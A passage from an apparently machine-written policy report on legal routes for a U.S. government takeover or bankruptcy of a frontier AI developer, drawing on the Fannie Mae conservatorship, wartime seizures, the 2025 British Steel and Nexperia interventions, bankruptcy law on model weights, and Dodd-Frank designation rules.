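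FHFA immediately acquired all the powers of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders, directors and officers. Lockhart (2008) announced in *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* that he was replacing both chief executives, ending dividends and halting all lobbying. He wanted other managers and staff to stay. Shareholders kept their shares but lost control of the companies. According to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*, the agency lets the boards and managers make many decisions but keeps ultimate authority over every decision.

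The companies could sue within 30 days to have the conservator removed. Otherwise, under the act, "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" the conservator's use of its powers.

Legal control would have achieved little if lenders had still expected to lose money. Treasury therefore promised to cover any shortfall in each company's assets relative to its debts, up to $100 billion per company. If Fannie Mae's debts exceeded its assets by $5 billion, Treasury would pay it $5 billion, and Treasury's claim on the company would grow by the same amount. The act let Treasury invest only until the end of 2009, but because Treasury made its promise before then, the companies could draw on it for years afterward.

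In return, Treasury received $1 billion of preferred shares in each company, with a 10 percent dividend, and warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock. Taking 80 percent would have required it to add trillions of dollars of the companies' debts and guarantees to the government's balance sheet. The Obama administration doubled the limit to $200 billion per company in May 2009 and loosened it again that December. Together, the companies eventually drew $191 billion.

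### The profit sweep and the lawsuits

By 2012 the companies owed Treasury about $19 billion a year in dividends and had repeatedly drawn money from Treasury to pay them. That August, FHFA and Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a "net worth sweep", under which each company paid Treasury all of its net worth above a small reserve, or nothing if it had no excess. The companies soon became very profitable. By 2018 they had paid Treasury more than $285 billion, but these dividends did not count as repayment of its original investment.

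Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their main claim. The act lets FHFA do what it thinks best for the company "or the Agency", so the justices held that it could put the public's interest in a stable mortgage market ahead of the shareholders' interests. Because the sweep was within the conservator's powers, no court could undo it. The justices also held that Congress could not stop the president from firing FHFA's director at will. If Congress created a similar AI agency with a single director, that director would answer to the president too.

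Shareholders did better with a contract claim. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) reports that in July an appeals court upheld the $812 million in damages because FHFA had breached an implied duty to deal fairly with them. *Collins* had blocked an order against the conservator but had not ruled out damages for breach of contract. The appeals court refused to make the government return $48 billion, saying this would interfere with the conservator's authority. The damages are small next to what Treasury received, so the conservator's legal protection has mostly held.

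Leaving conservatorship has proved much harder than entering it. Officials thought of the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a "time out", but they have now lasted more than 18 years. Since 2019 the companies have been able to keep their profits, and their combined net worth had reached $179 billion by early 2026. But Treasury's claim on them had grown to $400 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. Treasury received no cash dividends in the last two fiscal years, while its claim rose by $26.8 billion in the second (U.S. Treasury, 2026). The Trump administration's effort to return the companies to private control had faded by November 2026, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

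### What is missing for an AI developer

| What the 2008 takeover relied on | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal charter | Congress created both companies and limited their business | OpenAI and Anthropic are companies under Delaware law |
| Existing regulator | FHFA inherited staff who already examined the companies | A federal centre tests some models, but developers take part voluntarily |
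| Takeover law | 12 grounds, protection for directors and limits on lawsuits | None |
| Money | Up to $100 billion for each company, later more | No fund for the purpose |

The lack of a federal charter matters least. Many banks have state charters, but federal officials can still take them over if they have federal deposit insurance. Congress could likewise require AI developers to accept the possibility of a takeover in exchange for something they need.

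Building a regulator would take longer. FHFA's examiners had years of experience with two companies but still misjudged how much trouble the companies were in. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. This access helps officials judge a model, but they would also need to know how much cash the company had, who could copy the weights and which staff kept the service running.

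A developer's board could let officials run the company without any new law. It could appoint the chief executive they chose, as AIG's board did in 2008, and promise to follow their instructions. But the directors would lack the 2008 act's protection from lawsuits, and creditors could still seize chips or cut off services the company had not paid for. Such an agreement might hold for a few weeks at a company that needed public money, but a solvent company would have no reason to sign.

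### Could the president simply order a seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that no statute or constitutional power allowed the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947.

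Courts still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI developer could argue that Congress had never considered such a company, and so had not ruled out the seizure. Opponents would reply that Congress has written takeover laws for banks, mortgage companies and large financial firms but not for this industry. Congress also let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The president would probably lose, even in an emergency, because Truman lost despite arguing that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers in combat.

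One old seizure power survives in the military draft law of 1948, which lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The law covers "articles or materials", so officials would have to convince a court that these include AI models or computing services. Even then, the law would not help against a developer that had filled its military orders but behaved dangerously elsewhere.

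An unlawful seizure might still work for a short time. A judge took three weeks to block Truman's order to seize the steel mills, and officials could stop a training run or secure the weights in much less time. But staff and cloud providers might refuse to follow instructions they expected a court to cancel.

### What would the owners receive?

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually base this on what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the takeover. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so officials' urgent need for the model would not entitle shareholders to more.

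A failing developer's shareholders might receive nothing. If it had $60 billion in assets and owed $80 billion, it could not even pay its creditors in full. The valuation would depend heavily on whether the valuer counted the benefit of a public rescue. When Britain nationalised Northern Rock, a failing bank, in February 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank would get no further government support. He concluded that the shares were worthless, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. An American court might well agree, since the trial judge in the AIG case awarded shareholders nothing for similar reasons.

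Buying a healthy developer would be very expensive. At its stock market value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would cost more than twice TARP's original limit.

A dangerous developer would be the hardest to value, because the government generally does not have to compensate people when it stops them from harming others. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, of which $200 billion depends on selling a model that could help criminals make biological weapons. If a valid law already banned such sales, buyers would not pay for those profits, and the government would owe about $300 billion. Without such a law, shareholders could argue for the full $500 billion. Congress could make a later takeover cheaper by passing clear safety rules first, and those rules might make the takeover unnecessary.

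Temporary control usually costs less than buying the company. During the Second World War, the government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine to prevent a strike and ran it for more than five months. The Supreme Court later held that the government had to cover the losses caused by its own decisions. In another wartime case, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent. An AI developer could lose customers worth far more in a few months, because many can leave with little notice.

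Bank investors have had less success with such claims, partly because they invested in an industry where a takeover is a known risk. AI investors accepted no such risk, but a law passed before a crisis would weaken their claims.

### Two takeovers of control in 2025

Officials can sometimes control what a company does without buying it. Britain and the Netherlands both tried this in 2025, when each feared that a company's Chinese owner was about to do lasting damage.

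British Steel's owner, Jingye, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain, and said they were losing about £700,000 a day. After talks over public money broke down, Jingye stopped buying enough raw material to keep them running. A blast furnace that cools down may never work again, so the government could not negotiate for long. It recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day.

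The act lets a minister tell a steel company in England how to use its equipment, for example by ordering it to buy supplies and keep its workers. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and do the work themselves. Managers who refuse without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. Supplies arrived within days and the furnaces stayed lit. Jingye kept its shares, but the government had to pay for materials, wages and overdue bills. By late 2025 it had provided more than £200 million, or over £1 million a day.

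The Dutch case involved Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving its technology and production to China. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on scarce goods for the first time. His order let him block or reverse harmful decisions for up to a year and stopped Nexperia from moving assets or replacing executives without permission. In a separate case brought by other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and gave an independent custodian control of nearly all the shares.

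China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. Nexperia's Chinese business stopped taking orders from the Dutch head office, which stopped sending it the silicon wafers it needed. Most of the cost fell on other companies, as carmakers around the world ran short of cheap but essential chips. Honda cut production in North America and expected the shortage to reduce its yearly profit by about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after China began to allow exports again, but the court's restrictions stayed in place.

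The British law is the better model for a developer about to switch off an essential service or dismiss its security staff, while the Dutch order suits one about to send its weights abroad. But the Dutch minister's authority was of little use at a factory in China, and American officials might likewise be unable to reach a copy of the weights in a developer's foreign data centre if the government there refused to cooperate.

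Congress, which took two weeks to approve TARP, would also struggle to match Parliament's speed. The British government had a large majority, and Britain has no written constitution under which a court could strike down the law. Congress would have to pass an American version before a crisis.

### Would the researchers stay?

Staff matter more at an AI developer than at a steelworks. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI developer, argues that a takeover could destroy the capability the government wants. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model, and much of the knowledge is held by a few researchers who understand why one experiment worked and another failed. They could quit, because California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and many of the best researchers are already too rich to need the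 job.

In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces Anthropic to remove limits on its model. Employees first work less hard, then three or four important people leave within a month. Their teams have to reorganise, and new models arrive late. Customers drift away, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A conservator could face a similar revolt, even with full legal authority to run the company. But Microsoft had offered to hire the OpenAI employees together, and they wanted a popular chief executive back. Employees might react differently if their company were bankrupt or had caused a disaster.

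jhallard's warning about investors has not come true so far. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military use, yet Anthropic later held the largest IPO ever. But that dispute was much milder than a takeover, and Anthropic's staff may have stayed partly because its managers resisted.

Officials could pay employees to stay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned about $210 million of retention payments for some 7,600 employees, or roughly $28,000 each on average. AIG's derivatives unit paid $165 million in March 2009 to keep staff while it closed out its trades. The public was furious, and the House voted to tax such bonuses at 90 percent. Payments at an AI developer would have to be much larger, since jhallard notes that Meta has offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each. Keeping 500 researchers at $20 million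 a year would cost $10 billion annually, and some would leave anyway because they objected to working for the government.

Safely stopping dangerous work would take far fewer people. Officials would need the engineers who know where every copy of the weights is, who can cut off access and shut down AI agents, and who can keep ordinary services running. Paying 60 of them $3 million each for six months would cost $180 million. They might also be more willing to stay, because they could see that leaving would make an accident more likely.

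Researchers who were no longer needed would still know how to build the dangerous model, and a rival might hire them to do it. Officials could offer to keep paying them while they did no AI work, but could not make them accept. If a developer's methods are the danger, losing staff is therefore a safety problem even if nobody wants the company to stay competitive.

### The case for and against nationalisation

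Some supporters of nationalisation think private companies should not decide whether to release technology that could cause mass deaths. A public owner could stop a profitable project without answering to shareholders and could guard the weights as carefully as military secrets. *The Cairo Review* argues that once a developer itself calls a model too dangerous for general release, it has accepted the main reason for state control. That goes a little too far, because a developer can agree that a model needs strict controls without agreeing to government ownership.

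Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that companies discover what works by competing, whereas officials would choose winners for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation to government control. His argument about competition is persuasive against permanent ownership of the industry, but it matters less for a company that is about to close or has already lost control of a dangerous model. His worry about speech applies even to a short takeover, since officials could change how a model answers political questions for millions of people.

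A government may also be a less cautious owner than the company it replaces. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had controlled the company, it could have removed both limits. Nationalisation would make AI safer only if the officials in charge wanted to be more careful than the managers they replaced, and the same powers would pass to every later administration.

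The government may be able to get much of what it wants without owning developers. *The Cairo Review* predicts "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private but accept security clearances, government testing and priority access for the state. It says an outright takeover is likely only after those arrangements fail or a crisis occurs. This seems right, because a healthy developer would be expensive to buy and a takeover would raise many legal questions.

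For a developer that has run out of money, a conservatorship lasting a few months would be much better than permanent ownership. It could keep the service running and the weights secure while officials looked for a buyer. A fixed end date that only Congress could extend would make it harder for the conservatorship to continue for years, as Fannie Mae's has.

If a solvent developer is doing one dangerous thing, the government needs a power to give specific orders, like Britain's, so that officials can stop the work without paying for the whole company. Full ownership makes more sense if the technology is too dangerous for any private company to have. But then the government would have to take over every developer that could build it, because if it seized only one, the others could carry on.

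## What happens to model weights when a developer goes bankrupt?

If no company buys a failing developer and the government does not take it over, it will probably end up in bankruptcy court, as Lehman did. A bankruptcy judge's main job is to see that creditors get as much as possible, in the right order, and the model weights would be among the property available to pay them. Congress wrote the Bankruptcy Code in 1978, and no court has yet decided how it applies to the weights of a frontier model.

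### Filing, and who takes charge

Most companies enter bankruptcy voluntarily, but creditors can force one into it. Under the U.S. Code's *Case Administration* (2024), three creditors can usually do this if the company owes them a combined total of at least about $21,000, the current threshold, in undisputed, unsecured debt. If the company objects, the creditors must show that it is generally not paying its debts on time. Until the judge decides, the company can keep selling its property unless the judge forbids it, so its managers could sell a copy of the weights.

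Everything the company owns when the case begins goes into an "estate". Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code is meant for reorganising a business, and the existing managers normally stay in charge under the judge's supervision. Chapter 7 is for closing a business, and a trustee takes over, sells the assets and pays the creditors. The trustee can keep the business running only with the judge's permission and for a limited time.

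Chapter 11 is safer than Chapter 7 if the managers are competent, because the people who know where the weights are can stay in their jobs. If the managers are dishonest or grossly mismanage the company, the judge can replace them with a trustee. But a trustee is usually a lawyer or an accountant, and the bankruptcy code does not require anyone in the case to know how to guard a model. It also does not require the company to tell a safety agency that it has filed. If the company runs out of money during Chapter 11, the case can be converted to Chapter 7, and a new trustee then takes control just as staff are leaving.

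### What the automatic stay stops

Filing for bankruptcy triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company, collecting debts or seizing property. A Senate report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Automatic stay* calls this "a breathing spell". A lender could not take the developer's chips or weights, even if the developer had pledged them as collateral.

The protection is weaker for property that a creditor took before the filing. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2020) backed the city of Chicago, which had kept impounded cars after their owners went bankrupt. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that merely keeping the cars did not break the rule against taking control of a bankrupt person's property. A lender that had seized a copy of the weights the day before the filing could make the same argument for keeping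 it. The judge could still order the lender to return the copy, but would struggle to confirm that the lender had not made another.

Lenders can also ask the judge to lift the stay if their collateral is losing value and nobody is compensating them. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders would probably ask soon. The judge normally has to respond within 30 days, or the stay ends for that property. If a lender then repossessed the servers, customers would lose the service, and the lender might get any weights still on the disks.

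Regulators have more freedom than lenders. The police-power exception lets a government enforce its police or regulatory powers despite the stay. To decide whether the exception applies, courts ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interests, and whether it is carrying out public policy or settling a private dispute, according to the Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*. An agency can win a fine against a bankrupt company but must collect it through the bankruptcy case.

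It used to be unclear whether the exception let officials seize property. In 1997, Shepard complained in *Dissent From Procedural Recommendations to the Bankruptcy Code* that an agency risked sanctions if it took hazardous goods from a bankrupt company without the court's permission. Congress widened the exception in 1998 through a law on chemical weapons. The American Bankruptcy Institute had warned in *S. 610 Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* that the change went far beyond chemical weapons. The exception still has force. Kotler and Heaton (2026), in *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions*, discuss a 2025 ruling from Pennsylvania involving a bankrupt energy company.

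An agency could therefore order a bankrupt developer to shut down a dangerous model, but only if some other law gave it that power. No general federal law sets security standards for model weights. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers the security of unreleased weights. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but a fine will not deter a company that already can't pay its debts.

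A bankruptcy judge can also block a regulator with an injunction, even when the stay does not apply. In 1988 a judge did this for the Hunt brothers, who had speculated in silver. The judge reasoned that defending a commodities case would distract them from reorganising and that they seemed unlikely to offend again. Shepard pointed to about 35 published decisions on such injunctions and objected that even a temporary one could leave the public exposed. A developer would have a much weaker case than the Hunts if its model were still causing harm.

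### Who owns the weights

The bankruptcy estate gets only the rights the developer had in the weights. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, says companies usually protect weights as trade secrets. That protection depends on taking reasonable steps to keep them secret, and a failing company that has cut its security staff may struggle to show that it did. A leak could also make the weights almost worthless to a buyer, so creditors have their own reason to pay for good security before a sale.

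Most legal writing on AI bankruptcies is about companies that adapt somebody else's model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues) deliberately excludes companies that both develop and provide their own models. A company that adapts another's model depends on a licence, and courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence that it could not transfer without the owner's consent. In the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, it generally cannot keep the licence, even if it only wants to carry on as before (Morgan Lewis, *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic train their own base models, so they are less exposed to this risk, though they may use patents or data under similar licences.

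Training data is a bigger problem for a frontier developer. If a publisher ends a licence for articles used to train a model, it is unclear whether anyone can still lawfully use the model. No court has ruled on this, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026). A bankruptcy sale can protect the buyer from many claims about what the seller did, but not from claims about the buyer's own use of the model.

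In 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the downloaded files, but it did not have to destroy its models. In 2021, however, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete algorithms it had built with users' photos. A regulator could probably seek a similar order against a bankrupt developer under the police-power exception, and buyers would offer less for weights they might have to delete.

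Companies with a licence to the weights may also have a right to keep using them. If a bankrupt company cancels a licence to its trade secrets, the licensee can usually keep its rights by continuing to pay, and those rights normally remain in force after a sale of the company. In October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so an OpenAI bankruptcy would probably not end Microsoft's use of them.

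A hospital that only sends requests to a developer's model has much less protection. If the developer cancels the contract, the hospital can claim damages as an unsecured creditor, but it probably can't force the developer to continue the service. Baker Donelson suggests that customers arrange for an outside firm to store a copy of the weights and release it if the developer becomes insolvent. That would help customers with enough computing power to run the model, but each arrangement would create another copy to guard.

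Lenders can't be sure of their rights to a developer's weights. Weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral in loan documents, and a bankruptcy trustee can cancel a claim that a lender failed to register properly. If one lender has a claim on the weights and another on the chips, each needs the other's cooperation to sell a working service.

The best-known AI bankruptcy so far, that of Builder.ai, did not settle how courts should treat weights, training data or AI licences. Builder.ai, a London company, said its AI made it easy to create apps. In May 2025 a lender took $37 million from its accounts, and the next month a related American company, Engineer.ai Corp., entered Chapter 7 in Delaware. The case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI, but it also showed how much a lender can take before the automatic stay begins.

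### How a sale would work

The quickest way to sell a bankrupt developer would be a section 363 sale, like those of Chrysler and General Motors. A first bidder usually signs an agreement, others can then offer more, and the judge approves the winner. Creditors normally get about three weeks' notice, but a judge can shorten this. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on a Monday, and a judge approved the sale of its North American business to Barclays early that Saturday.

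Creditors vote on a Chapter 11 reorganisation plan but not on a section 363 sale. Jacoby (2023), in *Unbundling Business Bankruptcy Law*, argues that this gives buyers and lenders too much power. Her main example is the Weinstein Company, a film business with nearly 30,000 contracts, whose buyer got a long time to choose which ones it wanted. An AI developer's buyer would like the same freedom to keep the cheap computing contracts and decline the rest.

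Bankruptcy law has a safeguard for personal data. If a company wants to sell such data in a way its privacy policy does not allow, the judge must have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman explains how the sale could affect people's privacy and suggests alternatives, but can't veto the sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, an ombudsman reviewed the sale of its customers' data, and state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened. The judge approved a sale to a nonprofit linked to the company's founder.

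That process would cover a developer's stored conversations with users, but not the danger of its models. It could also miss dangerous information in company records. Spencer Fane describes a growing market for bankrupt companies' staff messages and code archives, which AI developers want as training data. At a frontier developer, those records might explain how to build the dangerous model, so a trustee who sold them could spread the method without selling the weights.

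The government's foreign-investment review also applies to bankruptcy sales, and it can lead the parties to split up a company. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it for about $257 million, while a small American company bought its military business.

Export controls on weights are less settled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department could still send the bankrupt developer an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Neither foreign-investment review nor export controls would stop an American buyer with poor security from keeping the weights in the United States.

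A sale can leave copies of the weights with the old company, its cloud providers and its staff, so the judge's order should list the known copies and require the seller to delete them. The order alone can't confirm that nobody has kept a copy, because that depends on who has physical custody of the weights.

### Why creditors prefer a quick sale

Suppose a bankrupt developer owes $8 billion to lenders with a claim on all its assets and $24 billion to unsecured creditors such as cloud providers. It has stopped training, but inference and security still cost $1.6 billion a month more than customers pay, and security accounts for $50 million of that. The highest bidder offers $12 billion, while a bidder with much better security offers $11 billion.

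| Billions of dollars | Highest bidder after 30 days | Safer bidder after 30 days | Safer bidder after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale proceeds | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Paid to secured lenders | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Paid for security and inference during the case | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 of the 4.8 owed |
| Left for unsecured creditors | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Unsecured creditors' recovery per dollar owed | 10 cents | 6 cents | 0 |

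Unsecured creditors lose $1 billion if the judge chooses the safer bidder, and they lose everything if the sale also takes 90 days. Secured lenders get their $8 billion in all three cases, but they would still want a quick sale because a long delay could push the price below what they are owed. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* notes that frontier models lose their value within months, so the bid might well be lower after 90 days.

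Guarding the weights is a small part of the cost, so cutting the entire security budget for 30 days would give unsecured creditors only a fifth of a cent more per dollar owed. Most of the pressure comes from the cost of inference and the difference between the bids. Creditors want good security until the sale closes because a leak before then would ruin the price, but they would lose nothing if the weights leaked a week later.

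The developer would have to borrow money to keep operating during the case. A judge can let a new lender be repaid before the old ones, but only if the old lenders are protected against losing money as a result. In the 90-day case they would lose $1.8 billion, so they would object. The new lender can also set a deadline for the sale and threaten to stop funding the company if it is missed. Jacoby notes that the evidence is mixed on whether such quick sales get the best price.

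### What a judge could do about it

A bankrupt developer can choose a lower bid that is more likely to close, and a judge can approve it. This puts a foreign bidder that might fail a security review at a disadvantage. It would be harder to reject an American bidder that was careless about safety but had cash ready. A judge who gave up $1 billion of the creditors' money for public safety could easily be reversed on appeal unless a statute supported the decision.

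Cheaper conditions would have a better chance. The judge could have experts check each bidder's security before the auction, keep the weights' location out of public court records, and refuse to let the company dismiss its security staff before the buyer is ready. A trustee can sometimes make secured lenders pay to preserve their collateral, which should include guarding pledged weights. But lenders often require the company to waive this right before they fund the case.

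An independent examiner could investigate whether managers had neglected security. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a judge must appoint an examiner in a large Chapter 11 case if the US trustee asks for one. The US trustee is a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, so the government could request an examiner without a new law. But the examiner's report might take months, and the sale could be over by then.

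Congress could create a security ombudsman modeled on the patient care ombudsman in healthcare bankruptcies. The judge must normally have a patient care ombudsman appointed within 30 days of the filing. The ombudsman reports every 60 days and must alert the court immediately if care is getting much worse. A security ombudsman would have to start within a day or two, and would need access to the systems that store the weights and the power to ask the judge to halt a sale.

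Officials could also pay creditors to accept the safer bidder. In the example, this would cost $1 billion. The Defense Production Act fund may have less than half that amount left, and officials might not be able to use it lawfully for this purpose.

### Could a trustee simply abandon a dangerous model?

A trustee can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. When Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt in 1981, it had more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers in New York and another 400,000 gallons in New Jersey. The trustee abandoned the New York site, removing the 24-hour guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York had to clean up most of the site, for about $2.5 million.

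In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A judge who allows abandonment must set conditions that adequately protect the public. But the majority called this a narrow exception and said it did not cover speculative future violations.

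The rule could extend to weights, because it is not limited to chemicals. A state would need a suitable safety law and evidence of a specific danger, such as tests showing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A general fear that criminals might misuse the model would probably not be enough. California's law might qualify in some cases, but it mainly requires developers to follow their own plans, and its rules on securing weights apply to unreleased models.

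The four dissenting justices thought it was usually enough to warn the authorities, who could then guard the site themselves. They would have made an exception for an emergency that only the trustee could prevent, and gave the example of dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. Abandoned weights could be that kind of emergency, since a thief might copy them before officials had found all the servers.

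Weights are much cheaper to make safe than Quanta's oil, because a trustee who knows where every copy is can delete them for almost nothing. Creditors would therefore have little reason to object to deleting an obsolete model. A dangerous model that is still valuable is a harder problem. Several companies might bid for its weights, whereas few people wanted Quanta's oil, and *Midlantic* limits a trustee's power to abandon property, not the power to sell it. States would have to rely on their ordinary safety laws, which a trustee running the business must obey.

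If officials took over guarding the weights, they might not recover the cost. The Supreme Court did not decide whether New York's costs should be repaid before unsecured creditors' claims. A federal appeals court gave Tennessee that priority in 1987 for work at a bankrupt metal company's hazardous site. Even with that priority, officials might recover nothing if all of the developer's assets were collateral for secured lenders, who would still have first claim on them.

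### How nuclear plants are different

A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison than waste oil, because it can be both dangerous and valuable. Nobody can transfer a reactor's licence without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent, even in bankruptcy. The owner must immediately tell the commission about a bankruptcy filing. The owner must also show that money will be available to dismantle the reactor, usually by building up a separate trust fund that ordinary creditors can't reach.

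FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned four nuclear reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. The reactors kept running during the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the transfer of their licences to the reorganised company in December 2019, and the company left bankruptcy two months later.

Congress could require a similar fund from AI developers while they still have money. At $50 million a month, $600 million would pay for a year of security at the developer in the example. The fund could keep paying guards and engineers even if every other bill went unpaid, and it would reduce the pressure to sell before officials had checked the buyer. A rule requiring official consent to any transfer of the weights would let officials reject a careless buyer, which a bankruptcy judge may be unable to do. But the rule would protect the public less than the nuclear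 rule does, because an employee could copy the weights and take them home, which is impossible with a reactor.

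## Could the Dodd-Frank liquidation powers be used or copied for AI developers?

After Lehman collapsed, Congress decided that some financial companies were too important to leave to a bankruptcy judge. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets officials supervise such a company while it is healthy, and Title II lets them close it in an orderly way if it fails. No other American law comes as close to what officials would need if a large AI developer ran out of money. But the act covers only financial companies, and officials have never used Title II.

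### How officials choose companies to supervise

A systemic designation is a formal finding that a nonbank financial company needs Federal Reserve supervision. It is made by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Two thirds of the Council's voting members must agree, including the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. They must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature, size or interconnections of its business, could threaten US financial stability.

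A designated company must follow stricter financial rules and write a living will, a plan for going through bankruptcy without harming the financial system. The largest banking groups must write one too. If the Fed and the FDIC find a plan unconvincing, they can restrict the company's growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business. Jeffery Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reports in *Too Scared to Use* (2026) that early plans cost companies between $500,000 and $105 million a year to prepare.

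The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and General Electric's lending arm. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The judge objected that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble or considered what supervision would cost the company. The council dropped its appeal after Donald Trump became president. It has also withdrawn the other three designations, so no company is designated today.

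The council's designation policy has changed with each administration. In 2023 it dropped the requirements to weigh costs against benefits and to assess the likelihood of distress, and in March 2026 it proposed restoring both (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Under the proposal, the council would first ask existing regulators to deal with risky activities across an industry, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. The company would then normally get 180 days to fix the problem. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very' high bar for nonbank designation* describes how difficult this would make new designations, and Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* opposes the change for that reason. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports no vote on the proposal.

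A copy of Title I for AI developers would have to work faster than a 180-day grace period allows, because a developer with 75 days of cash would be bankrupt long before the period ended.

### Why no AI developer qualifies

Title I applies only to companies "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, meaning at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets must be financial. Title II covers bank holding companies, companies designated under Title I, and others that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from finance. In April 2013, the Fed completed its rule on how to apply the Title I test. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that business groups had warned of lawsuits if the council designated companies without such a rule.

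About $14.5 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have had to come from finance to meet the threshold. The Fed's list of financial activities includes processing financial data for others, so some of what a developer earns from banks and insurers might count. Even if a third of Anthropic's revenue came from such work, the company would be far below the threshold.

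The asset test is no easier to meet, because a developer's main assets are computing equipment and technology. Anthropic also has a lot of cash, but keeping its own money in the bank probably does not count as a financial business. OpenAI would fail for the same reasons, and so would Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

Officials would find this test harder to stretch than the law they used in 2008, when Treasury treated General Motors as a financial institution. The test sets a fixed percentage, and a judge can check whether a company meets it before a Title II receivership begins.

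Dodd-Frank could still help if a developer's failure brought down one of its lenders. An investment company that had financed data centres might well meet the test of getting 85 percent of its revenue from finance. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) describes the July meeting at which Treasury staff discussed the council's working group on AI. If that group found out who held the debt, officials would at least know which lenders to watch.

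### What happens in a Title II liquidation

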